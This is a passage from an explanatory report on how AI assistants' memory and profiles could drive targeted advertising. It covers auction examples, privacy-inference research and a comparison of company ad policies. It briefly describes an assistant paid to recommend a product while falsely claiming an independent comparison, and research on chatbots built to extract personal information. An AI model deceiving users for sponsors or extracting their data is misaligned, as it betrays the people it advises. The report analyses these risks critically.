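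Meanwhile, a behavioural advertising network with code on many sites has recorded Ray visiting apartment listings eleven times and a page comparing payday loans three times. It labels him "moving soon" and "looking for credit", and shows him a credit card ad while he reads about football. The network has no category for separated people, but it can choose this ad without one.

Ray also borrowed $400 from an online lender two years ago and paid it back. The lender uploads its past customers' email addresses to a social network, which finds Ray's account and shows him an ad for another loan. The lender knows he has borrowed before but doesn't know his marriage has ended.

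Ray has told his assistant much more. He has asked how to explain his separation to his daughter, whether he must keep paying for a car in both names, and how to ask his landlord for another ten days. The assistant's profile of him now includes the separation and his daughter's age. The assistant has also inferred from the dates of his financial questions that he runs short of money in the last week before payday and, perhaps wrongly, that he feels guilty about his daughter.

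Four days before payday in December, Ray asks for ideas for a birthday present under $30. His message doesn't mention his separation or his debts, but his profile does. An advertising system that used only the message would probably show him an ad for a toy shop. One that used the profile could show him an ad for a lender or a family counsellor, and could time it for the days when he has the least money.

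### How a profile changes the winner of an auction

Several advertisers usually want the same space, so the company holds an auction. In 2002 Google introduced a system in which advertisers bid for clicks and pay only when someone clicks. As Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, explain, Google ranked ads by multiplying each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply the estimated chance of a click. An ad with bid $b$ and predicted chance of a click $p$ therefore gets the score

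$$s = b \times p.$$

The prediction matters because a high bid earns the company nothing if nobody clicks. A $10 bid for an ad that one person in 1,000 clicks is worth 1 cent each time the ad appears, while a $1 bid for an ad that one person in 50 clicks is worth 2 cents.

The winner pays just enough per click to beat the runner-up. If the winner is ad 1 and the runner-up is ad 2, the price is

$$c = \frac{b_2 \, p_2}{p_1}.$$

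In this hypothetical auction, three advertisers are competing for the ad space below the answer to Ray's question about a present. They have asked to show ads in conversations about gifts or shopping on a budget.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click from the message alone | Score | Chance of a click with the profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy shop | $1.50 | 3% | 4.5 cents | 2.5% | 3.75 cents |
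| Online lender | $6.00 | 0.5% | 3 cents | 2% | 12 cents |
| Debt advice charity | $0.40 | 0.5% | 0.2 cents | 4% | 1.6 cents |

Without the profile, the toy shop wins and pays $1.00 for a click. With it, the lender wins and pays about $1.88. The provider's expected income per thousand showings rises from $30 to $37.50.

The lender's ad won because the provider's software had learned from earlier clicks that people with profiles like Ray's often click on loan ads. The lender did not change its bid, select any personal trait or see Ray's chats, and no employee has to write a rule about separated men. Even a small change in the prediction could have been enough, because with the toy shop still at 3%, the lender would win with any prediction above 0.75%.

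Ray is most likely to click on the charity's ad, but the charity loses both auctions. To win the auction that uses his profile, it would have to bid more than $3 per click. Companies describe ads chosen this way as "relevant", a word that covers the predicted click but not the effect of the bid.

Actual auctions use more factors. Instagram, for example, adds a score for the ad's quality, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" without publishing a formula. Predictions can still skew an ad's audience in practice. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads, including ads for different jobs with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

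To test whether viewers' own clicks caused this, the researchers also ran ads with images that were more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image, which suggests that it was predicting who would be interested before anyone had reacted. The audience also varied with the budget. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, apparently because women cost more to reach.

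The experiment covered only the researchers' own ads on Facebook in 2019, but it shows why checking the options advertisers can select is not enough. EU law bans online platforms from targeting ads through profiling based on sensitive data, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors tested two platforms' compliance. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to select sensitive categories, and TikTok's auditors checked that the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords. Neither test would detect a prediction that favours one group when the advertiser has selected nothing.

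### What a click can give away

An advertiser can also learn about a person when that person sees or clicks on an ad. This concern goes back to experiments that the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova ran on Facebook in 2010. Facebook promised not to give advertisers users' personal information, but *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) showed how advertisers could infer it anyway.

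Korolova began with a friend who had hidden her age from everyone on Facebook. She bought several ads aimed at women who worked at the friend's workplace and had attended her college, a description that fit only the friend. The ads differed only in their target age, from 33 to 37. Facebook reported that only the ad for 35-year-olds had been shown, and the friend was indeed 35. She did not have to click on the ad, and the test cost a few cents. With the same method, Korolova correctly inferred the sexual orientation of a woman who had shared it only with her Facebook friends.

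A second method used clicks to infer things that people had never entered on Facebook. An attacker could aim an ad about marital difficulties at one colleague and see whether they clicked. The colleague would not know that nobody else had seen the ad. For ethical reasons, Korolova tested the method only with harmless topics.

A week after Korolova reported her findings, Facebook began suggesting a wider audience to advertisers whose ads would reach fewer than about 20 people. She pointed out that an attacker could get round this by creating more than 20 fake accounts. In 2018, Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that advertisers could still reach a single person on Facebook without that person knowing.

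Korolova's methods depend on aiming an ad at one known person, which an advertiser can't do if it may choose only topics. But a click can still reveal something when the provider's software chooses the audience. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users have recently separated, and that they are 20 times as likely as other users to be shown a furniture company's ad and click on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person who clicks has separated are

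$$\frac{5}{95} \times 20 = \frac{100}{95},$$

which is a probability of about 51%. Of 100,000 users, 5,000 are separated. If 2% of them see the ad and click, that makes 100 clicks. The other 95,000 users click at a twentieth of that rate, 0.1%, which adds 95.

The factor of 20 could arise because separated people are five times as likely as others to click on the ad once they see it, and the provider is four times as likely to show it to them. If the provider showed the ad equally often to everyone, the probability after a click would be only 21%. The rest of the increase comes from the provider's use of the profile, which the advertiser never sees.

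The ad doesn't have to mention separation. Korolova, citing earlier research, noted that an advertiser could show a neutral ad only to gay men, so that anyone who clicked would reveal his orientation. Similarly, the furniture company's ad could show an ordinary small sofa. If Ray clicks and enters his name for a quote, the company has the name of someone with about an even chance of being separated. Even without knowing how the provider chose the audience, the company can discover the link to separation by noticing how many customers from the ad mention one.

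A 51% probability is weak evidence about any one person, and the company would be wrong about 95 of the 195 people who clicked. For a trait that only 0.5% of users have, the same factor of 20 gives a probability of 9%. Several ads that suggest the same trait would be more revealing, unless they all depend on the same clue.

Removing sensitive traits from the profile would only partly help, because other information can stand in for them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) gives the example of musical taste, which an advertiser can use to exclude people by race because most users interested in country music are white and most interested in R&B are Black. Similarly, apartment searches and questions about joint bills could stand in for separation from a partner.

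Other people can also learn about a user from the ads that user sees. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of 435,000 ads that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen, and asked it to infer the users' traits. The researchers were considering what someone could learn through a browser extension, such as a coupon finder, that secretly collects the ads on its user's screen.

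The model identified users' gender correctly 75% of the time and their age bracket 41% of the time. It identified their exact income bracket only 9% of the time, about the same as chance, but its guesses were closer on average than random ones. The researchers describe the results as accurate, but the improvement on gender is smaller than their comparison suggests. They compared the model with guesses based on the national census, but men made up about 64% of the people in that test, so answering "man" every time would have been right about that often. The ads still revealed something about who had seen them, and ads chosen from an assistant's profile could reveal more.

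### Choosing the ad, wording it and shaping the answer

In Ray's auction, the provider uses the profile only to choose among finished ads. The lender wrote its ad, and everyone who sees it gets the same text. OpenAI's advertisers also supply their own headlines and descriptions. A researcher who finds such an ad can check its claims for everyone who sees it, although the choice of audience remains hidden.

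A provider could also use the profile to choose the ad's wording. The assistant's language model might write "Borrow $100 until Friday" for one user and "Give her the birthday she deserves" for Ray. The loan is the same, but Ray's version uses the assistant's guess that he feels guilty. Korolova described a crude form of this in 2010, in which an advertiser puts a target's name in an ad. A person had to write each version then, but a model could write millions, and a public library of ads would have to store all of them to be complete.

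Advertising from an assistant's profile differs most from other targeted advertising when the profile shapes the assistant's own answer or purchase. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* gives the hypothetical example of Layla, who signs up for a boxing class. Her assistant tells her that she needs equipment by Monday and offers a few choices within her budget. She wonders whether these are good products or only advertised ones, but she has little time and buys one. She can't tell whether anyone paid for the recommendation. If an agent places the order for her, she may not see the alternatives.

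Researchers have already designed auctions for ads inside answers. *LERA* (2026) describes one that decides whether and how to include an ad in a chatbot's reply. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) lists other proposals in which advertisers bid for a place in a summary, or to influence a model's choice of words or its fine-tuning. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) treats neurons, the small computing units inside a model, as goods for sale, so that a company could set how strongly the model recommends each brand. It also warns that a model might neglect users' welfare to promote sponsored options.

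*LLM-Auction* (2025) shows how such a system could learn. Its researchers invented 3,000 people with ages, interests and other details, and had a language model write five questions for each. A second model answered the questions and could choose from 100 real ads to work into its replies. The training rewarded replies likely to earn clicks and penalized too many ads and bad formatting. The researchers note that they could add measures of credibility and bias to the reward. Without them, the training would not discourage misleading recommendations that people clicked on.

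These are research designs. OpenAI says in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, but that promise still allows advertising in other parts of the conversation, such as suggested questions. Perplexity, an AI search company, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions, which put an advertiser's subject into the user's next message without changing any answer.

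### How new is it?

In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited the remark when OpenAI announced its first tests of ads. According to Privacy International, companies that grew rich on targeted advertising would now have much more intimate data to target with.

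One objection to treating assistants as different is that search and social platforms already infer as much about people. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that web companies inferred people's interests and demographics from their behaviour, and used them for advertising, long before assistants had memory. Zaman and Garimella's comparison also supports the objection, because search histories revealed some traits better than chats did. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some people justified sharing personal information with chatbots by saying that other platforms already had it.

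Older advertising systems also use sensitive data to choose ads. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) tested searches about health, sexuality and religion on an iPhone with personalized ads turned off. The first result was an ad matched to the sensitive subject. Apple explains in its settings that it may use a search query to choose ads even when personalization is off. But this is search advertising, in which the person types the subject, so the test doesn't show that older systems infer as much as an assistant could.

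The objection is largely right about which traits a company can infer. Someone who has used the same search engine for fifteen years has probably revealed more to it than to an assistant they recently started using.

People write differently to chatbots, however. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80% of the messages to chatbots contained more than 20 terms, while a traditional search query has two to four. Participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) tended to type keywords into a search engine and full questions into a chatbot. A longer message has room for the user's reasons, which keywords usually lack. Ray might type "payday loan Kansas City" into a search engine but tell his assistant about the car, the landlord and his daughter's birthday. Longer messages aren't always more personal, though, since they may contain a pasted contract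 or a page of code.

A chatbot can also ask users for more information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people were much more likely to reply with details such as "I have painful itching" when a health chatbot asked clarifying questions than when they used an ordinary one. The questions were for the benefit of users, who needed advice that fitted their symptoms, but a company could use the same technique to fill gaps in an advertising profile. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to extract personal information and found that the largest of three language models obtained the most.

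*The Typing Cure* (2024), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, reports that the ease of conversation led some to share more than they intended. But one participant would discuss feeling overwhelmed and avoid more personal matters, because she feared that someone might find her chats one day. No study has yet compared how much the same people disclose to a search engine and to an assistant, so the size of the difference is unknown.

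An assistant's memory can also turn a passing question into a lasting description of the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in four countries and found that the memory system condensed temporary questions about symptoms into fixed diagnostic profiles. A stored memory that someone "has a heart condition", even if it is false, is easier to use in choosing an ad than a search log showing that they once looked up chest pain.

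Whether advertising from an assistant's profile is new depends on how the provider uses the profile. Using it to choose a finished ad is what search and social platforms have done for years, though the assistant has more detailed information about the user. Wording an ad for one person, or favouring a sponsor in an answer, gives the advertiser influence over a system that the user has asked for advice. Search engines could also let advertisers influence what they suggest, but according to *Sponsored Questions*, most popular ones have policies that keep advertisers' bids from affecting suggested searches, though Google makes an exception for some publishers' pages. A search engine also shows competing links side by side, whereas an assistant may give a single recommendation, with reasons that fit what the user has told it.

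A company that owns both a search engine and an assistant can also learn more from the two together than from either alone. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) followed people's use of both over two months and found that they tended to search at the start of a task and talk to assistants further into it. The researchers considered the linked records more sensitive than either set alone, and left the content of the conversations out of their study. A company that linked the two sets for advertising could see Ray's first search for an apartment, his questions about the lease, and the evening he asked how to make $60 last until Friday.

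## What AI companies' advertising uses today

In the United States and many other countries, OpenAI can use ChatGPT's memories about a person and their past chats to choose the ad under an answer. Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on its social networks. Other companies either base ads only on the current conversation or search, or have promised to keep ads out of their assistants.

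### Who sees ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. It says ads may appear for people on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that its age prediction, described earlier, identifies as belonging to minors. The February test covered only logged-in users, but OpenAI's current rules also allow ads for people who haven't logged in.

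ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear below its answers. In October, OpenAI announced another format, which shows product images while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Temporary chats have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads, but then they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations on sensitive topics, which include personal health, mental health and politics. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the excluded topics as "health, mental health or politics". The addition of "personal" may allow ads next to general health questions, such as which vitamins are in spinach.

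The topics OpenAI names do not include debt or divorce, and financial companies that meet its criteria can advertise. The rule also limits where an ad appears, not what OpenAI uses to choose it. In the invented example, Ray's request for a cheap birthday present involves nothing sensitive, but OpenAI's help page on ads does not cover whether an earlier chat about an illness could affect the ad under a question like his.

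### From a conversation to an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in a technical post of October 21, 2026, "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance", listed on its *Engineering* page. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the system's steps.

The software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, the same kind of vector that assistants use to search old chats. It then looks for matching ads in an index that finds nearby vectors without comparing the conversation with every ad. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads.

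The system checks each candidate ad for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, spread out each campaign's budget, and remove duplicates. An auction then sets the placement and the price. Finally, the system can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

The language model helps select which ads enter the auction, and an ad that isn't selected can't win, however high the bid. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, well above the toy shop's $1.50 bid in Ray's auction.

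A different model writes a neutral introduction for each ad. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) describes an automated feature that also lets OpenAI modify advertisers' headlines, resize their images, adjust links and translate text to make ads more relevant. This is a convenience for advertisers if "relevant" means relevant to the conversation, but outsiders would find the wording much harder to check if OpenAI ever rewrote a headline to suit one person's profile.

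### What the separation from answers covers

OpenAI runs the ad services, models and code separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. If the ad system is slow or fails, the answer still arrives. By default, ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear below its answers. A user can share an ad with ChatGPT by choosing "Ask ChatGPT", and it may then refer to that conversation in later chats.

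The ad system reads ChatGPT's answers as well as the user's messages, and when personalization is on, ChatGPT adapts those answers to the user. Suppose ChatGPT remembers Ray's money problems and replies that a $12 kite would leave him enough until payday. The ad system then reads about payday, which Ray didn't mention in his question.

Running ads on separate servers from ChatGPT makes it difficult for an advertiser to change an answer while ChatGPT is writing it. Separate servers would not stop a company from training its chat model to steer more conversations towards shopping, which would create more good places for ads. OpenAI promises that it doesn't optimize for time spent and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" answers. Whether it keeps the first promise depends on how it trains its models.

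### Personalization on and off

Users in countries with personalized ads have two settings. "Personalize ads" controls all ad personalization, and "Past chats and memory" controls whether those two sources contribute to it. The table is based on OpenAI's description of what each setting allows.

| Information | Both switches on | Only "Personalize ads" on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|---|
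| Current conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertiser's hints and targeting choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered details in ChatGPT's current answers | Yes | Unclear | Not listed |
| Ads the user hid or clicked, and topics drawn from ad data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Past chats and memories | Yes, if memory is on | No | No |

OpenAI does not say whether these settings are on by default, but its illustration shows both switches on, and its instructions explain how to turn personalization off. In February it also wrote that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, and it did not mention any choice by the user. An American on the Free plan who has never opened these settings is therefore probably getting ads based partly on their profile.

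Personalized ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland, so OpenAI presumably chooses ads there as the last column describes. OpenAI's statements seem to conflict because its February post described the American test, while its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), from August 31, says that the use of a person's wider ChatGPT history depends on the country and the user's settings.

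In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 countries. The European Economic Area and Switzerland together also have 31 countries, so the stricter rule probably covers the whole expansion. It does not cover the United Kingdom, where OpenAI launched ads on August 11. Because the rule applies only "initially", OpenAI could introduce personalized ads in the rest of Europe later.

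Turning personalization off may not remove a user from advertisers' lists. OpenAI includes advertisers' targeting choices among the signals it always considers, and only signals from the user's wider history depend on the personalization setting. Someone who turns the setting off could reasonably expect it to limit advertisers' targeting too.

Users can see and delete their ad history and the topics that OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. OpenAI stops using the deleted data for ads but may keep it for up to 30 days. Deleting this data does not delete the chats.

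### 404 Media's test campaigns

The targeting options became clearer in October 2026, when 404 Media bought the two ads about ChatGPT's privacy mentioned earlier. The first option Cox reports is a "context hint", a description of conversations where the ad might fit. 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or current technology and AI. These hints guide the matching but are not exact keywords, so an advertiser can't be sure which conversations its ad will appear in.

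The second option is a custom audience. An advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. The advertiser can then aim ads at those people, exclude them, or change how much it bids to show them ads. Cox notes that this is fairly standard in the advertising industry but users may not expect it from a chatbot.

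Advertisers can upload the addresses and numbers as plain text or as hashes (scrambled strings). 404 Media asked whether OpenAI hashes the plain-text ones itself, as Meta's system does. OpenAI repeated that it accepts both but did not answer the question. Its spokesperson said that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself make an ad appear.

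An advertiser can aim ads at a list only if it has at least 25,000 people on it. Cox first describes this minimum as the number of entries, but OpenAI's reply refers to matched users, which is stricter. If one address in four belonged to a ChatGPT user, the advertiser would have to upload 100,000 addresses. The 25,000 minimum is more than a thousand times the audience size at which Facebook began warning advertisers after Korolova's experiments.

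The minimum list size applies to lists of people to include, but advertisers can still use shorter lists to exclude people. An advertiser might therefore be able to target one person by including a list of 25,000 people and excluding a second list of all but one of them. This would fail if OpenAI also checks how many people remain after an exclusion. Someone could test this safely by using their own account as the target.

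Custom audiences also conflict with OpenAI's help page for users, which says that OpenAI shows ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT". A shop's customer list comes from outside ChatGPT, as do the reports OpenAI receives through two of its tools. Its Pixel is code that advertisers place on their websites to report what visitors do there, and its Conversions API lets an advertiser's own servers send similar reports. OpenAI uses both to measure campaigns and improve their results. The help page's description is accurate about chats, which OpenAI doesn't give to advertisers, but it omits this outside data.

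### From one country to 89

In May 2026, OpenAI added a tool that lets businesses buy ads without going through its sales staff. At the time, it wanted to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). On August 31, it announced that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

That was fast growth for a product less than seven months old, but far below the pace OpenAI needed. Even at $1 billion a year from the first day, ads would have earned only about $560 million by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have had to earn the other $1.94 billion in four months, a rate of about $5.8 billion a year. A company that far behind has a strong reason to make each ad more valuable. In Ray's auction, using the profile raised the provider's expected income by a quarter.

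ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries by October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, but it also gives 63 countries in September, and adding 26 makes 89. The Information also compares more than 100,000 advertisers in October with 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's own figure counts everyone who has run a campaign since February, including those who have stopped, so the number of active advertisers may have grown less than this comparison suggests.

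OpenAI has also opened its ad system to outside companies. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* named Adobe, Criteo and other advertising technology firms as partners, and said that OpenAI's system "controls all delivery decisions". OpenAI has since signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space, according to three people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers use the two companies' software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads.

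On ordinary websites, ad exchanges often send details of each visitor to many potential bidders, including those who lose the auction. OpenAI's arrangement could avoid this if OpenAI matches ads to users itself, because bidders then don't need to know who the user is. The effect on privacy depends on whether OpenAI sends the exchanges anything about the user or the conversation when it requests an ad.

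A newer format gives advertisers information more directly. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that open when a user clicks on the sponsoring business's ad. OpenAI's general rule is that advertisers see only the messages users send them directly. But if Ray clicks on a sofa ad and the furniture company's agent asks when he is moving and who will live with him, he may tell the company about his separation. His statement would be much stronger evidence than the click in the earlier example.

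### Whether Dots carry ads or feed them

OpenAI offers its agents, Dots, only on plans without ads, the cheapest of which is Plus. An account with a Dot therefore has no ads to personalize.

This could change for someone who cancels Plus and keeps using ChatGPT on the Free plan. OpenAI's help page lists "past chats and memory" among the possible signals for selecting ads and mentions neither Dots nor connected apps. If a Dot saved a fact from its user's email as an ordinary ChatGPT memory, the page doesn't rule out using that fact to select ads after the switch. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses information this way. A clear rule about data from agents would matter more if OpenAI ever brought Dots to the Free plan.

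### Meta AI and Muse

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on its social networks. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that the policy covers both text and voice. It does not apply to users in the UK, the EU or South Korea. OpenAI's ads usually relate to the conversation above them, so a user can guess why they appeared. On Facebook, an ad for hiking boots might be based on a chat the week before, a liked photo or a visit to a shop's website, and the user can't easily tell which.

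Meta says it does not use conversations on certain sensitive topics, including health, sexual orientation and political views, to choose ads. It is unclear how Meta will identify these topics, according to a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some participants worried that providers would use their questions to advertise related products.

A topic filter can miss a sensitive fact revealed in ordinary conversations. In the made-up pregnancy example, a question about nausea would probably count as health, but the questions about cheese and alcohol-free wine look like questions about food, even though they also pointed to pregnancy. Meta could keep its promise and still show more ads for baby clothes to women who had asked those questions.

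Meta has separately promised to keep Muse's conversations and machine data out of its ad systems. This promise is stronger than the one about Meta AI because it isn't limited to a list of topics. But people can use both assistants in WhatsApp, and a question about a loan could affect their ads if they ask Meta AI, while Meta promises it won't if they ask Muse.

Muse can also create records in Meta's other services. When it arranges a sale on Facebook Marketplace, Facebook has a record of the sale whatever happens to the conversation. Meta's promise, as worded, covers the conversation and the machine. It would be stronger if it also covered what Muse does on Facebook for its user.

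### The other companies

Google sells ads around AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in some countries inside them. It chooses these ads with its existing auction and signals, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). That statement does not rule out adding them later.

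Microsoft shows ads below Copilot's answers and chooses them using the whole conversation in a session. An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to what the user has discussed. This makes it easier to see why an ad appeared, but it may also make the ad sound like the assistant's own advice, since both appear as text in the same conversation.

Amazon began placing ads in Rufus, its shopping assistant, in 2024. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that there would be opportunities for advertising in Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's Grok. If xAI put paid suggestions inside answers, it would go further than OpenAI, which promises to keep ads separate from answers.

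Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. The promise rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users haven't asked for. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered. Apple sells ads in its App Store, but its terms for Apple Intelligence, described earlier, don't allow it to use the requests it handles in its cloud to choose ads.

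### Which promises outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether ads are labeled and whether they appear on paid plans or in temporary chats. Researchers can also study who gets ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who gets them on the free and low-cost plans.

The rule about sensitive topics is also testable. A researcher can hold conversations about illness from an account that normally gets ads and count how many appear. If OpenAI showed ads in 1% of such conversations, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

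$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Three hundred conversations without an ad would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, if the test conversations resemble real ones. The test would be less informative about indirect mentions of illness, which OpenAI's software is more likely to miss.

To check the personalization switch, researchers could repeat the comparison of two accounts with different histories, but with personalization turned off in both. Any lasting difference in the ads would need another explanation, such as a custom audience or the accounts' locations. The promise that ads don't influence answers is harder to test, because ChatGPT often words the same answer differently across attempts. Comparing many answers before and after a company starts advertising might reveal a large effect but could miss a slight preference for advertisers.

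Researchers can also record what a chatbot's website sends to other companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) did this with prompts such as "pregnancy test near me". Three chatbots sent the text of prompts and parts of answers to Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that a website's owner can replay them. Fifteen chatbots shared conversation addresses or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies. This method can detect data leaving a user's browser, but not data passed from one server to another.

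That makes Meta's promise about Muse one of the hardest to verify. A tester could tell Muse about an unusual hobby, mention it nowhere else, and watch for related ads on Facebook. If such ads appeared repeatedly, they would be evidence against the promise, but their absence would prove little, since Meta might have no advertiser for that hobby or might use the information less obviously. An auditor with access to Meta's internal systems could check the promise much more reliably.

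| Product | Confirmed practice | Public promise | What the terms or wording would permit | Can outsiders check the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, United States | Ads on Free and Go, chosen from the conversation and, with personalization on, from past chats and memory | Ads don't affect answers; advertisers don't see chats | Using old conversations on any topic that the help page doesn't exclude | Labels and placement, yes; answers, only partly |
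| ChatGPT, EEA and Switzerland | Ads on Free and Go | No personalized ads "initially" | Introducing personalized ads later | Partly, with paired test accounts |
| OpenAI's Dots | Available only on plans without ads | No ads on those plans | Possibly using memories a Dot saved, if the user moves to an ad-supported plan | Absence of ads, yes; later use of data, hardly |
| Meta AI | Text and voice conversations help choose ads on Meta's social networks | No use of conversations on listed sensitive topics; UK, EU and South Korea excluded | Using ordinary conversations that hint at a sensitive fact | Partly, with test accounts |
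| Muse | No ads from Muse data confirmed | No sharing of conversations or machine data with ad systems | Possibly using records of what Muse does on Facebook | Hardly, without internal access |
| Google | Ads around and inside AI Overviews | No current plans for ads in the Gemini app, as of January 2026 | Changing those plans | Presence of ads, yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, chosen from the whole session | Ads stay separate from the answer | Using everything said earlier in a long session | Placement, yes; influence on answers, only partly |
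| Amazon | Ads in Rufus | None specific to Alexa+ identified | Ads in Alexa+, which Jassy has raised with investors | No promise to check |
| Grok | Musk announced paid suggestions in 2025 | None identified | Paid suggestions in answers | No promise to check |
| Claude | No ads | No ads, sponsored answers or unrequested product placements | Reversing the promise, with an explanation | Visible ads, yes; hidden influence, only partly |
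| Apple Intelligence | No ads | Cloud requests used only to answer them | No advertising use of those requests | Partly; Apple lets researchers inspect its cloud software |

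## Whether knowing the user makes an assistant's advertising manipulative

Most of the companies' promises concern where ads appear and who sees the data, but critics worry more about what the ads do to people. A lender that could target Ray using everything his assistant knows about him might get him to borrow money he would otherwise have managed without. Calling this manipulation requires a definition, because all advertising tries to influence people and much of it does so fairly.

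### One frightened customer and three ads

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. A third term, *exploiting a vulnerability*, is needed for cases without deception. It means using a state that weakens someone's judgement, such as fear, grief or lack of money, to get a decision they would probably not make otherwise.

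Nora, a hypothetical user, lives alone. Since a burglary next door in October, she has told her assistant several times that she lies awake listening for noises. A company that makes a $60 door alarm wants to advertise it to people like her.

Nora asks her assistant which locks suit an old wooden door, and a labeled ad for an alarm appears under the answer. The ad gives the alarm's price, loudness, score in an independent test and return period. Even if the provider used her profile to choose it, the ad is persuasion rather than manipulation, because she can check every claim in it and decide against the alarm.

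Now suppose the sponsorship is inside the answer. The assistant tells Nora that it has compared the leading alarms and that this one is best for her door, but it has compared none of them, and the maker has paid for the recommendation. This is manipulation even if the alarm is good, because Nora believes she is getting independent advice.

The last ad appears at 2:10 a.m., when Nora asks how to get back to sleep. It has a label and reads "Is your back door locked?" above a button that orders the alarm in one tap. The system chose that hour and that question because they work on frightened people. The ad exploits a vulnerability, but Simon's description of manipulation would not cover it, since it contains nothing false and nobody has deceived Nora.

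One way to tell these ads apart is to ask whether each would still work if Nora were told why she was seeing it. The afternoon ad would still work with the explanation "You asked about locks." The other two would probably fail with "The maker paid us to call this the best" and "You buy more when you are frightened." The test has exceptions, such as a crisis line that advertises at 2 a.m. because people are distressed then. Few would object to that ad, because calling is in the person's own interest. So what the ad gets someone to do also matters. If Nora would have bought the same alarm the next morning anyway, the night-time ad used her fear but did her little harm.

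### The argument in four claims

The case against advertising from an assistant's profile combines four claims:

1. The assistant knows its user's weak points.
2. Messages tailored to a person work better than general ones.
3. The provider earns more by using what it knows.
4. The user can't detect it.

If all four are true, a provider could profitably deceive or exploit its users without their noticing, but that would not show that any provider does so.

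### What the assistant knows about weak points

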